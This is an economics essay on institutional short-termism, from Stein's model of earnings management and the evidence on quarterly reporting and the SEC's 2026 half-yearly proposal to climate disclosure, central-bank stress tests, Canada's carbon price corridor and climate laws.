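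Incentives change as the deadline approaches. A member of Congress who votes for a tax rise ten years early asks voters to give up money for a benefit they can't yet see. At the deadline, the alternative is an immediate 22% cut for people who vote, so the cost of reform and its benefit arrive before the same election. The fund is due to run out in the same quarter as the 2032 presidential election, when a senator elected in November 2026 and the president elected in 2028 will still be in office. In 2026, the crisis is also about as close as it was in the five-year version of Jacobs and Matthews's experiment, where support was higher.

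But a deadline also lets politicians know how long they can safely wait, and waiting removes some of the gentler options. The 1983 law gave people 17 years' notice before the retirement age began to rise. To give the same notice before the end of 2032, Congress would have had to act by 2015. A reform passed at the last moment has to rely more on measures that raise or save money immediately, such as higher taxes, cuts for people who have already retired, or borrowing.

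Congress can also remove or postpone the deadline by changing the law that lets the programme pay benefits only from its trust funds. It could cover the shortfall from general taxation or borrowing, or combine the retirement fund with the healthier disability fund, which would postpone the date to 2034. Any of these would avert the cut in 2032 without reducing the programme's cost.

Canada acted without such a close deadline, so reform doesn't require an imminent crisis. Still, the American experience suggests that a fixed deadline can force a decision when the conditions for early action are absent, provided that missing the deadline would hurt people who vote. Climate change has no such deadline, because no law cuts anyone's income by a fifth on a set date because of past emissions.

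## Quarterly earnings and long-term investment

Every three months, investors compare a listed company's earnings with analysts' forecasts. Managers who fear missing the forecasts may cut spending that would have paid off years later. Giving up greater long-run value for a smaller near-term gain is called short-termism. Many economists used to doubt that an efficient market would allow it. They reasoned that investors who knew a company was sacrificing future profits to improve this quarter's earnings would pay less for its shares, so a manager who wanted a high share price would gain nothing.

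### Stein's model

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) presents a model in which managers sacrifice good investments even though investors are never fooled.

A company's underlying earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can observe the two separately, so investors treat some of any good result as lasting and raise their forecasts. Managers can also raise this year's earnings by an amount b at the expense of next year's, perhaps by neglecting customers or turning down a promising project. Next year's earnings then fall by c(b), so that

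reported earnings = underlying earnings + b this year − c(b last year)

A company can raise this year's earnings by b dollars by giving up projects that would pay off later. The first dollar costs it no more than investors' normal return, so if that return is 10%, a dollar today costs $1.10 next year. Each further dollar costs more, because managers have to give up better and better projects. The company is therefore worth most when b is zero, but investors can't see b.

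The manager owns shares. She will sell a fraction π of them at the current price and keep the rest. Stein mentions several reasons why she might care about today's price, including a possible takeover, a need to issue new shares, and pay that depends on the share price. If she moves an extra dollar into this year, investors raise their forecast for every later year by α, and the shares gain α/r in value. She goes on moving earnings forward until the last dollar costs next year

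c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × α / r)

If π is zero, this comes to 1 + r and she makes the right choice. With a return of 10%, an α of 0.2 and a π of only 5%, an extra dollar now adds $2 to the value of the shares, of which she collects 10 cents, and she bears only 95% of next year's loss. She will keep bringing dollars forward until an extra one costs $1.27 next year. In effect, she demands a 27% return from new projects when shareholders would accept 10%.

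Investors expect managers in this position to move earnings forward, and they adjust for it. Suppose underlying earnings are 100 a year and managers always move 10 forward from the next year, which reduces that year's earnings by about 12. The company then reports about 98 each year, and investors add back the difference to value it correctly.

Suppose a new manager decides to stop. She has to bear the 12 from last year, so the company reports 88. Investors can't see that she has stopped. They add back 2 as usual, conclude that underlying earnings have dropped to 90, and lower their forecasts by 2 a year, which takes 20 off the value of the shares. Later reports would correct the mistake, but by then she may have sold shares or lost the company to a bidder. If investors trusted managers not to move earnings, each manager would have a reason to abuse that trust, so it wouldn't last. Stein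 compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone would prefer honest earnings but no manager gains by being the first to report them.

The economist Michael Jensen blamed short-sighted management partly on managers who held too little stock and so cared too little about its price. In Stein's model, managers become more short-sighted when they care more about the current price.

### Which investments managers cut

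Investors can easily identify spending on a new factory, so Stein expected managers to cut it last. He thought the investments most at risk were those that look like ordinary running costs, such as extra staff to look after clients, or low prices that win customers who will stay for years. Much of the spending that prevents slow harms probably looks like running costs too. A company that skimps on maintenance or safety training reports higher profits, and outsiders may not learn why for a long time.

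The pressure also depends on how much current earnings reveal about later ones. If k is the variance of lasting changes in earnings divided by the variance of temporary ones, then

α = √(k + k²/4) − k/2

A k of 0.05 gives the α of 0.2 in the example. Investors learn almost nothing from this year's earnings at a start-up whose main product does not exist yet, so it can lose money without much damage to its share price. A fund manager told Stein that analysts of such companies joked that they didn't worry about current earnings until those earnings turned positive.

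In the model, short-termism is hard to test for because share prices would rise on news of investment whether or not managers were holding back. Prices do tend to rise when companies announce new investment, and Jensen took this as a sign that managers had no reason to hold back. But an announcement is better news if managers approve only projects that return 27% than if they approve everything above 10%.

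Stein gives one suggestive example, the semiconductor maker Analog Devices. In 1980 it set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had invested more than $28 million in over a dozen of them. Accounting rules kept these firms' losses out of Analog's earnings until 1985, when a new rule brought them in. The losses then averaged 18% of Analog's profits over three years. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, before recovering to $6.1 million. The timing fits the model, but Analog's own research budget, which also reduced its earnings, kept growing quickly throughout.

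### Executives, private firms and the whole economy

Executives readily admit to short-termism. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal surveyed 401 of them for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). More than three quarters would give up economic value to make earnings smoother, according to Haldane and Davies's summary in *The Short Long* (2011). Managers also said they would reject a worthwhile project if it made quarterly earnings miss analysts' forecasts, and that they did so to satisfy investors.

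Other surveys support this. In 1995 James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that chief executives of large American companies discounted future cash flows at about 12%, well above what shareholders earned on average. In 2011 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers asked executives of large British companies to choose between £250,000 tomorrow and £450,000 in three years. Most chose the £250,000, which implies a discount rate of more than 20%.

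Executives who admit in the survey that they would sacrifice value don't say how much, and they face no consequences for their answers. Managers with few good projects also have a reason to blame investors. Comparing publicly traded companies with privately held ones is more useful.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compared listed American companies with matched private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less, and they responded less when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if short-termism were the cause.

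Companies choose whether to list, though, and those that stay private may differ from listed ones in ways that matching on size and industry can't remove. The study also measured investment in fixed assets, which Stein expected managers to protect. Either investors find such spending harder to judge than he supposed, or something other than his mechanism explains part of the gap.

In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry compared companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. The two groups should be similar except for what some managers did to meet the forecasts. Research spending grew more slowly at the companies that just met their forecasts, and they later innovated less. Managers who just missed were paid less. Terry then built these incentives into a model of economic growth and found that short-termism slows growth by a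 small fraction of a percentage point a year.

Small effects on growth compound. A loss of 0.05 percentage points a year, for example, would leave national income about 1.5% lower after 30 years. In Terry's model, profit targets also benefit shareholders by stopping managers from spending on projects that mainly serve themselves. Jensen had made a similar point about stock market pressure in general. If investment falls after a takeover, the new owners may have cancelled wasteful projects or good ones, and accounts do not show which.

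### How heavily investors discount the future

Managers could be short-sighted because investors are. To measure this, Haldane and Davies, then both at the Bank of England, started from the usual theory of share prices. A share should be worth its expected dividends and later price, discounted at the interest rate on safe government debt plus a premium for the company's risk. They added a factor x for excess discounting. Leaving out the risk premium,

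value today = payment × (x / (1 + r))^t

When x is 1, there is no short-termism. When x is 0.95, investors take off an extra 5% for each year of delay. Haldane and Davies illustrate the effect with three projects that each cost $60, using an interest rate of about 8.5%:

| Project | Payments | Value today, x = 1 | Value today, x = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $28 a year in years 6–10 | $73 | $49 |
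| B | $10 a year in years 1–10 | $66 | $52 |
| C | $16 a year in years 1–5 | $63 | $55 |

A patient investor would accept all three and prefer A. The short-sighted investor ranks them in the opposite order and would not pay $60 for any of them.

They estimated x from share prices and dividends for 450 American and 174 British companies between 1980 and 2009, adjusting for each company's debt and for how strongly its shares moved with the market. They found no short-termism for 1985–1994, when x was 1.001. For 1995–2004, x was 0.938, and it was below 1 in all seven industries they examined. With an interest rate of 8.5%, an x of 0.938 has the same effect as a discount rate of nearly 16%.

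A press release for the Bank of England's *The short long* (2011) said that under myopia cash flows lose more than 99% of their value within 25 years. That is true only if x, the measure of short-termism, is 0.90, the strongest case in the paper. At 0.95 the loss takes 35 years, and at the estimate of 0.938 it takes about 32. Ordinary discounting also accounts for much of the loss. Even with no short-termism, at a rate of 8.5% a payment 25 years away is worth only 13% of its face value, and one 57 years away is worth less than 1%.

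The 25-year figure extrapolates far beyond the data. Haldane and Davies estimated x from dividends and prices up to five years ahead, and the figure assumes that investors apply the same extra discount in every later year. The estimates also vary a good deal. When Haldane and Davies estimated x separately for each of the 20 years, it averaged 0.99 and was significantly below 1 in nine of them, eight of those in the second decade. When they pooled all the years, they got 0.937, slightly lower than the estimate for either decade, which suggests that the pooling method affects the result.

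The economist Philip Booth raised a more basic objection in *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Haldane and Davies assume that a saver who wants 4% a year on a one-year investment also wants 4% a year on a twenty-year one. If savers want a higher yearly return for tying up their money longer, a market that serves them well will discount distant profits more heavily, and the test would count this as short-termism. Booth also argued that the discount had grown because British governments had raised taxes on pension funds, abolished tax relief on life insurance, and encouraged long-term investors to hold bonds instead of shares.

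Booth's logic is sound, but he gave no evidence that savers want such a premium, or that it is large enough to explain an extra 6% a year. British pension policy can't explain much about a sample in which almost three quarters of the companies were American. And if he is right, companies still have trouble financing distant projects, but savers, or the governments that tax them, are to blame instead of investors.

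Property prices suggest that some buyers are very patient. In England and Wales and in Singapore, people can buy a home outright or buy a lease for a fixed number of years, often 99 or 999. Someone who buys outright pays extra for the right to live there, or collect rent, after a lease would have run out. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel (2015) compared sales of otherwise similar homes and found that those with 100-year leases sold for more than 10% less than those bought outright. So buyers were paying substantially more for benefits at least a century away, which implies a discount rate below 2.6% a year.

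If home buyers had discounted future rents at 8.5% a year, and rents had stayed level, a 100-year lease would have sold for within 0.1% of the full price. The buyers will die before such a lease ends, but they expect to sell the home to someone who cares about the remaining years, or leave it to their children.

The lease prices are consistent with Stein's argument, because nobody can quietly sacrifice a building's long-term value to raise this quarter's rent, and home buyers, unlike shareholders, don't rely on a manager who may leave. But the prices count against the assumption that people who pay for distant benefits discount them at a constant, high rate. Haldane and Davies use that assumption to get from a few per cent a year to a loss of 99%.

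Traders who hold shares for only a few days can also reward long-term investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that they don't need to wait for a modernised factory to pay off, because the share price rises as soon as other investors recognise the factory's value. Rapid trading does harm only through another fault in the market, such as prices that swing for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects.

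The Harvard law professor Mark Roe doubts that short-termism does much damage to the economy as a whole. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he argues that if stock markets were depriving American companies of long-term investment, research spending should have fallen, but it has risen as a share of the economy. Investment in plant and equipment has weakened in other rich countries too, including some where the stock market has far less influence over managers. When a listed company turns down a good long-term project, a private company or a venture capital fund may take it up.

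Roe's evidence is stronger against a growing crisis than against a constant drag, because research spending can rise and still be lower than it would have been without pressure to meet forecasts. Terry accounts for companies' effects on one another and still estimates a cost, but it is small enough to be consistent with the trends Roe describes.

### Britain's experiment with quarterly reports

Stein's model gives only weak grounds for expecting companies to invest more when they report less often, as they should if frequent reports cause short-termism. Halving the number of reports need not halve the pressure on managers. Over half a year, temporary ups and downs in earnings partly cancel out while lasting changes add up, so each report reveals more and investors react to it more strongly. If α was 0.2 for quarterly reports, it might be about a third for half-yearly ones.

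According to EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?*, Britain made quarterly reporting mandatory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014, while the EU adopted its requirement in 2004 and abolished it in 2013. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) studied both British changes and found that companies that had to start reporting quarterly did not noticeably cut their investment. More of them began to publish forecasts of their earnings or sales, and more analysts followed them.

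Abolishing the quarterly reporting requirement changed little. Fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing quarterly reports, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). Nallareddy and his colleagues found that the companies that stopped lost some analyst coverage and did not invest more than those that continued.

This is probably the best evidence on the effect of reporting frequency, but it comes from a mild version of the policy. British companies could meet the quarterly requirement with a short description of their business, without full accounts, so managers may have felt little extra pressure. Also, only a few companies stopped in 2014, and they chose to stop. The British experience does show fairly clearly that most companies keep reporting quarterly when the law no longer requires it.

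### The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports

The United States may soon run a larger test. Under the SEC's proposal of 5 May 2026, a company could replace its three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. It would opt in by ticking a box in its annual report and could not switch during the year. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as a quarterly one and have the same deadline, 40 or 45 days after the period ends.

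American companies reported half-yearly from 1955 until 1970. As Cohen and colleagues recount, the SEC switched to quarterly reports partly because a 1969 study under one of its commissioners, Francis Wheat, concluded that they would give investors more regular and useful information. The agency asked for public comments on reporting frequency again in 2018, after President Trump called for half-yearly reports, but kept the quarterly requirement. Trump repeated the call in September 2025.

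Supporters of semi-annual reporting hope it will lengthen companies' horizons and encourage more of them to list. The number of companies on American exchanges has fallen from about 7,800 in 1997 to 4,700, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants to reverse the decline. Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, and Warren Buffett wrote in 2018, in a passage quoted in Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025), that markets' focus on the short term discouraged companies with a longer view from going public. The same paper quotes a petition in which the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange for companies with long-term strategies, blamed mandatory quarterly reports for volatile prices and too little investment in innovation. The SEC also expects the change to save companies money and reduce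 distractions for managers, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026).

Many investors oppose the plan, and most respondents to one survey favoured keeping quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) describes warnings from investment advisers' and analysts' associations that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients. A fund manager who can telephone the finance director would probably cope better with six months between reports than someone with a few shares in a pension account. Letting companies choose how often to report could also make their reports harder to compare (Persson, 2026, *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*).

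*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites research linking less frequent reports to excessive swings in share prices. It also says that neither Britain nor the EU has had higher valuations, easier capital raising or more new listings since dropping the quarterly requirement. This casts doubt on the SEC's hope of attracting companies to the market, though much else has affected European stock markets since 2014. Professors at the University of Pennsylvania's business school similarly argued in November 2026 that the proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

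Both sides may be exaggerating how much would change. Many companies would still need quarterly figures for their lenders or to sell new securities, and analysts would keep asking for them. In *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework*, Adams, Lesmes and colleagues (2026) expect the rule to change the form of quarterly reporting at many companies without ending it. Cohen and colleagues expect small companies to be the most likely to publish nothing between reports. Managers at those companies would be measured against forecasts less often, but investors would also have fewer chances to notice trouble.

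The rule would not apply to earnings forecasts. American law does not require companies to predict their earnings or hold calls with analysts, yet the executives in the 2005 survey worried about meeting analysts' expectations. A company could remove some of that pressure today, without permission from the SEC, if it stopped publishing its own forecasts.

By late November 2026, the SEC had not adopted a final rule. A&O Shearman expects final rules on the more advanced parts of the agency's agenda in early 2027, but doubts that all of them will remain in force after a change of administration. The reform is meant to help companies plan for the long term, but companies that suspect it will last only until the next administration have less reason to redesign their reporting around it.

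### Private profits and other people's losses

In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly on data centres and chips for AI. Much of the profit they hope for is uncertain and years away, but their shareholders have not stopped them. This suggests that investors will sometimes fund projects that take more than a few quarters to pay off.

AI spending is a weaker test of Stein's model. Investors can see a data centre, and Stein expected managers to protect visible investments. Accounting rules also spread its cost over several years of earnings, whereas a researcher's salary counts immediately. The four companies earn enough to pay for much of the building themselves, so they depend less on the current share price. They might also be overinvesting, since a patient market can still misjudge an investment. The spending therefore shows that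 large, rich listed companies can make long-term bets that investors can see. It is weak evidence about whether a mid-sized manufacturer will replace an ageing pressure valve.

The spending also does not show that markets take account of distant harms to other people. Shareholders, like the holders of the German utility bonds that Carney mentioned, can value distant payments to themselves and still ignore such harms. Carney blurs this difference when he treats short time horizons as the main obstacle.

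Longer horizons can even increase the harm. Project A in the table costs $60 and is worth $73 to a patient investor. Suppose it also causes outsiders damage with a present value of $30. Society would then lose $17 if the project went ahead, but the patient investor will fund it because none of the damage falls on her. The short-sighted investor, who values the profits at $49, will turn it down. An oilfield that takes ten years to develop is a real example of this kind of project.

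If a law made the company pay for the damage, a patient investor would reject a harmful project with quick profits. A short-term investor might still approve it, because the payment might not come due for decades. At an interest rate of 8.5%, a payment of about $347 in 30 years is worth $30 today. An investor with an x of 0.95, who discounts the payment by a further 5% for each year of delay, would value it at about $6.

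## Attempts to lengthen institutional horizons

A law that made companies pay for distant damage would give patient investors a reason to avoid causing it, if later governments kept the law. Some reformers try to make distant losses visible now so that investors and officials take them into account, while others try to bind later decision-makers so that a plan can outlast the people who made it. Carney's three proposals in 2015 took the first approach: companies would disclose their emissions and plans, regulators would run stress tests, and governments would publish a path for future carbon prices.

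### Climate disclosure

Companies already published a good deal about their emissions. Carney noted that more than 90% of the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, took part in some disclosure scheme, but investors could not easily compare the results. His model was a task force of banks, analysts and investors that had agreed on common disclosures for large banks after the financial crisis. The climate task force, chaired by Michael Bloomberg, published its recommendations in 2017. It asked companies to explain who was responsible for climate risk, how it affected their plans, how they managed it, and how much they emitted.

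Several countries turned this voluntary standard into law. Britain began to require such reports from its largest companies in 2022. When the task force disbanded in 2023, its work passed to the International Sustainability Standards Board, whose sister board writes accounting rules for much of the world. The rules fared worse where the political mood changed. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court two months after President Trump returned to office. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to exempt most of the companies that their sustainability reporting law was due to cover.

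There is little evidence that disclosure has moved much capital. Accounting researchers led by Benedikt Downar compared British listed companies, which have had to publish their emissions since 2013, with companies elsewhere in Europe, and found that the British companies later cut emissions more. But the companies may have done so to avoid embarrassment, and the result does not show that investors moved any money.

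Investors themselves tend to blame inadequate public policy instead. At a November 2026 meeting described in Portfolio's *Kimondták a pénzügyi vezetők* (2026), Damien Navizet of the French state investor Caisse des Dépôts said that without suitable public policies, investors struggled to judge the risks of climate projects in emerging markets. Olaf Sleijpen, president of the Dutch central bank, said that there was no shortage of capital and that the main obstacle was a lack of credible long-term climate policy. Carney's remedy depended on such a policy from the start.

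In 2021 Carney, as a UN envoy, also launched an umbrella group of financial alliances. Members of its banking arm, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. Republican officials in the United States accused such alliances of breaking competition law, and the six largest American banks left within about a month around the start of 2025. Banks in other countries followed, and the alliance closed that October. Banks faced no penalty for leaving, and staying had become expensive for those with American customers. Pension funds, which owe money decades from now, continued their climate work, according to Portfolio.

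### The Bank of England's stress test

An ordinary stress test asks whether a bank could survive a severe recession over the next few years. Carney hoped that a climate version could act as a "time machine" and reveal risks that were still far off. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) describes its first attempt, in which seven banks and building societies and a group of large insurers estimated their losses over 30 years in three scenarios:

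| | Early action | Late action | No additional action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price per tonne | Rises steadily from $30 to almost $900 in 2050 | Stays at $30 until 2030, then climbs to over $1,000 | No new policy |
| Warming by the end | 1.8°C | 1.8°C | 3.3°C |
| UK economy | Slower growth for a time | Short recession, 8.5% unemployment | Permanently slower growth |

Across the scenarios, losses averaged about 10–15% of annual profits. Late action cost the banks about £110 billion extra in bad loans, 30% more than early action, and about 40% of this fell in the first five years of the delayed transition. The worst scenario for insurers was the one in which governments did nothing. Life insurers' investments ended up worth about 15% less, and roughly 7% of insured households might have had to go without insurance because nobody would offer it or they could not afford it.

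Late action more than doubled the banks' loan losses, while inaction raised them by just over half. A banker who cared only about those 30 years would therefore prefer no climate policy to a late one, even though the Bank had moved some of the harm forward by using climate conditions in the no-action scenario that would otherwise arrive only later in the century. The Bank warned that losses from inaction would keep growing after the 30 years, and that banks were not good at estimating physical damage. A longer horizon captures more of a slow harm, but the choice of end date still affects which policy appears to cost least.

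The figures were also very rough. The most cautious firms estimated losses about ten times as high as the least cautious for the same corporate customers. The Bank's staff thought insurance losses in Britain might be up to four times what the insurers had submitted. But every firm had to assume it would keep its 2020 assets for 30 years, which probably exaggerated the losses.

The exercise pushed firms to improve their data and models, but its effect on their lending is less clear, since they broadly planned to follow their existing climate strategies in all three scenarios. The Bank had also said that it would not use the results to set capital requirements, so a bank that did badly would not have to raise more capital or pay smaller dividends, as it might after an ordinary stress test.

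The work has continued in Britain since the change of government. The Bank of England (2026) reported that it had collected new data in 2025 on possible loan losses over the coming years, a period much closer to the horizons bankers already use. The European Central Bank went further in 2026 and began to consider climate factors when banks offer corporate assets as collateral for its loans, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *ECB warns extreme water scarcity puts eurozone output at risk* (2026). If the central bank lends less against an asset exposed to climate risk, the bank that owns it has a reason to care about that risk now.

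### The central banks' climate network

The Bank of England built its scenarios on those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group that eight central banks and supervisors founded in December 2017. The three main US banking regulators joined between 2020 and 2022. All three left in 2025, generally citing changed priorities, according to *International Collaboration*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. The Federal Reserve left on 17 January, three days before Trump's inauguration.

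The departures damaged the network less than might be expected. The American agencies had attended its working groups but had never implemented its recommendations. NGFS's *Membership* (2026) lists 149 members and 24 observers in January 2026, and Liberia's central bank joined in April, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Joins Global Climate Finance Network As CBL Secures Ngfs Membership* (2026). Talbot said in *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor* that considering climate change is "now the norm, not the exception" for central bankers. The network has shown small signs of caution, such as listing one of its areas of work as "Central Bank Operations (ex-Net Zero)" on its website by November 2026.

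The scenarios themselves had a more serious problem. They rely on a damage function, an equation that converts changes in the climate into economic losses. In November 2024, the NGFS (2024) adopted a new function from a study that Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had published in *Nature*. The new function raised the estimated loss to the world economy from 6% to 33%, according to Macao News' *The economic cost of climate change may be far higher*.

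Critics then found that the study's global results changed a good deal if they left out one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained errors. They also argued that the study understated its uncertainty because it treated neighbouring regions as independent. Suppose a study covers 1,000 regions, ten to a country, and the results for regions in the same country have a correlation of 0.5. The study then contains about as much information as

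1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

independent regions, and its margin of error should be more than twice as wide. The researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version.

The study's corrected estimate of the loss in 2050 was 17% of world output, down from 19%, according to *Climate economics isn't broken* by the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school. The institute said its own projections, which use different data, were of the same order of magnitude. It also mentioned a critique, published by an American bank lobby group, arguing that the study's method exaggerated losses by adding up effects over too many years.

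The NGFS (2025) told users to keep the retraction in mind, promised an updated method by the end of 2026 and set up an independent scientific committee. Pielke (2025), in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*, complained that the network should have corrected the damage function at once. He has a point, since banks were still using scenarios that relied on a withdrawn study. The network had also based a fivefold change in its headline loss largely on one recent paper. A device that works by making a distant loss visible depends on people believing an estimate they can't check against experience for decades.

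### Carbon prices in Canada

A company deciding whether to build a carbon capture plant needs to know what it will save by not emitting carbon in 2040. Carney therefore suggested in 2015 that governments announce a carbon price corridor, with a minimum and a maximum price that both rise over time. As Canada's prime minister, he has had to decide how much of a planned rise in carbon prices to keep.

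Canada began charging consumers for the carbon in their fuel in 2019 and planned to raise the price to 170 Canadian dollars a tonne by 2030. The government returned most of the money to households in regular payments, but the opposition Conservatives campaigned successfully to "axe the tax". Carney ended the consumer charge in March 2025, on his first day as prime minister. The payments did not protect the policy, even though Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward money paid directly to them. Drivers saw the charge whenever they bought petrol, and many doubted that the payments made up for it.

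Carney kept the separate carbon price for industry. He rolled back several other climate measures during his first year but each time promised effective industrial pricing, according to CityNews' *Feds, Alberta nearing deal on $130/tonne industrial carbon price by 2040* (2026). Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry, tested that promise. It froze its price at $95 a tonne in 2025, and in December it loosened its rules so much that the market price of carbon credits fell as low as $17. A company that can buy a credit for $17 saves only $17 by cutting a tonne of emissions, whatever the official price is.

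The federal government could have imposed its own carbon-pricing system on Alberta, but Julie Dabrusin, the environment minister, said it had chosen co-operation over a court fight (Global News, *Feds didn't push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation*, 2026). Under an agreement that Carney and Alberta's premier signed in May 2026, the official carbon price will reach $115 in 2030, $130 in 2035 and $140 in 2040. The federal government then lowered its national price path to match, which put the 2030 price about a third below the earlier target of $170. If inflation runs at 2% a year, $140 in 2040 will be worth no more than $115 in 2030.

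In return, Alberta promised a minimum price for credits, which will start at $60 in 2030 and reach $110 in 2040, according to Mondaq's *Future Of Canada's Carbon Markets Anchored By Canada-Alberta MOU Implementation Agreement* (2026). Companies can pay the official price instead of buying credits, so that price acts as a ceiling. Together the two prices form a corridor much like the one Carney described in 2015. The minimum doesn't cover credits earned before it takes effect, so companies can still trade those for less than $60.

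The agreement also includes carbon contracts for difference. If a contract guarantees a company $120 for each tonne of emissions it avoids and the market price of a credit is $90, the governments pay the other $30. A later government that lets the carbon price collapse will owe more money, which makes the promised price costly to abandon. The contracts cover up to 75 million tonnes, but Canada and Alberta have each capped their liability at $600 million, a combined average of $16 a tonne. With a gap of $30, the money would run out after 40 million tonnes.

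Opinions of the deal depend on what people compare it with. Michael Bernstein, head of the climate policy group Clean Prosperity, told The Canadian Press that it was weaker than the old plan on paper but stronger in practice, because he had never expected the old plan to work. The climate scientist Simon Donner, a former chair of the government's net-zero advisers, likened it to removing the last bricks from a foundation. The Canadian Climate Institute estimated that the wider energy deal, which also supports a new oil pipeline, would do little to reduce emissions, according to *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

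Brezden (2026), in *New Canada-Alberta Carbon Capture Incentives Could Shift More Financial Risk to Taxpayers*, reports an energy finance institute's warning that the guarantees could move more of the financial risk of carbon capture onto taxpayers without fixing the projects' weak revenues. Putting some risk on taxpayers is part of how the guarantees work, because investors can rely on a government's promise only if the government, and so the taxpayer, loses something by breaking it.

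The precedent may be the most damaging part for a company planning a plant. A prime minister who had spent a decade explaining why investors need a credible carbon price lowered Canada's price path within 15 months of taking office. Investors will remember the change, even though he may well have been right that the old path would not have survived.

### Independent central banks

Carney wanted climate policy to become a little more like monetary policy, where governments have bound themselves with some success. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why governments might want to. In a simple version of the problem, a government dislikes inflation but gains when inflation is higher than people expected, because wages lag behind prices and companies hire more workers. If π is inflation and b is the value of a surprise, then

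cost to the government = π² / 2 − b × (π − expected inflation)

Once people have set their wages, the government gains b from another point of inflation and loses an amount equal to the current inflation rate, so it raises inflation until the rate reaches b. People anticipate this and expect inflation of b. If b is 6, the country gets 6% inflation with no surprise and no extra jobs. Zero inflation would be better for everyone, but nobody would believe a government that promised it. If the government gives control of interest rates to officials who gain nothing from surprise inflation, people can expect low inflation and get it.

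New Zealand made its central bank independent in 1989, Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, and the members of the euro area wrote the European Central Bank's independence into a treaty. These arrangements have outlasted many changes of government. Rich countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation, though this may be because voters who dislike inflation are more willing to create such banks. Independent central banks still face political pressure. President Trump has pressed the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates, and in August 2025 he tried to dismiss one of its governors.

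The model of an independent central bank does not transfer easily to slow harms. Voters notice high inflation within months, so a government that interferes with the central bank can expect a backlash before the next election. A central bank also has one main goal and its own tool for pursuing it. Cutting emissions involves thousands of decisions about who pays, from drivers to steelworkers, and elected politicians are reluctant to delegate them.

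Independence protects central banks' decisions from the next election, but their mandates still direct them to look only a few years ahead. Central banks have lasted partly because politicians keep control of the goal. In Britain, as Talbot explained, Parliament sets the Bank of England's objectives and the government spells out what they mean.

### Climate laws and the German ruling

The UK Climate Change Act of 2008 is an attempt to bind governments more directly. It originally required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% between 1990 and 2050. Parliament sets an emissions limit for each five-year period about twelve years in advance, on the advice of an independent Climate Change Committee. Ministers must publish plans for meeting each limit and reply to the committee's annual progress reports.

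Only a handful of MPs voted against Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, and it survived three changes in the governing party or coalition. A Conservative government strengthened its target to net zero in 2019. The Act also allowed campaigners to challenge the government in court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not meet the law's requirements, and ministers had to rewrite them. Britain met its first three five-year limits on emissions, which are now about half what they were in 1990. It is hard to say how much of this the Act achieved, because emissions were already falling when it passed. Much of the later drop came from closing coal power stations, which carbon prices and EU rules helped bring about.

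The UK's Climate Change Act limits total emissions but leaves the choice of policies to ministers, so it did not stop Rishi Sunak's government from delaying a ban on new petrol cars in 2023. In October 2025, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the Act. A simple majority in Parliament can do this, so the support of both large parties had protected the Act more than any of its clauses did.

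In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled partly in favour of claimants, including young people, who had challenged the country's climate law. The law set yearly emissions limits up to 2030 but included little detail on what would follow. The court reasoned that Germany had a limited carbon budget and that the law allowed it to use up most of this by 2030. Because almost everything people do still involves emissions, a government that had to stop them abruptly after 2030 would need to restrict people's freedom severely. The court held that the constitution protects freedom over time and that the legislature could not leave so much of the burden to later years.

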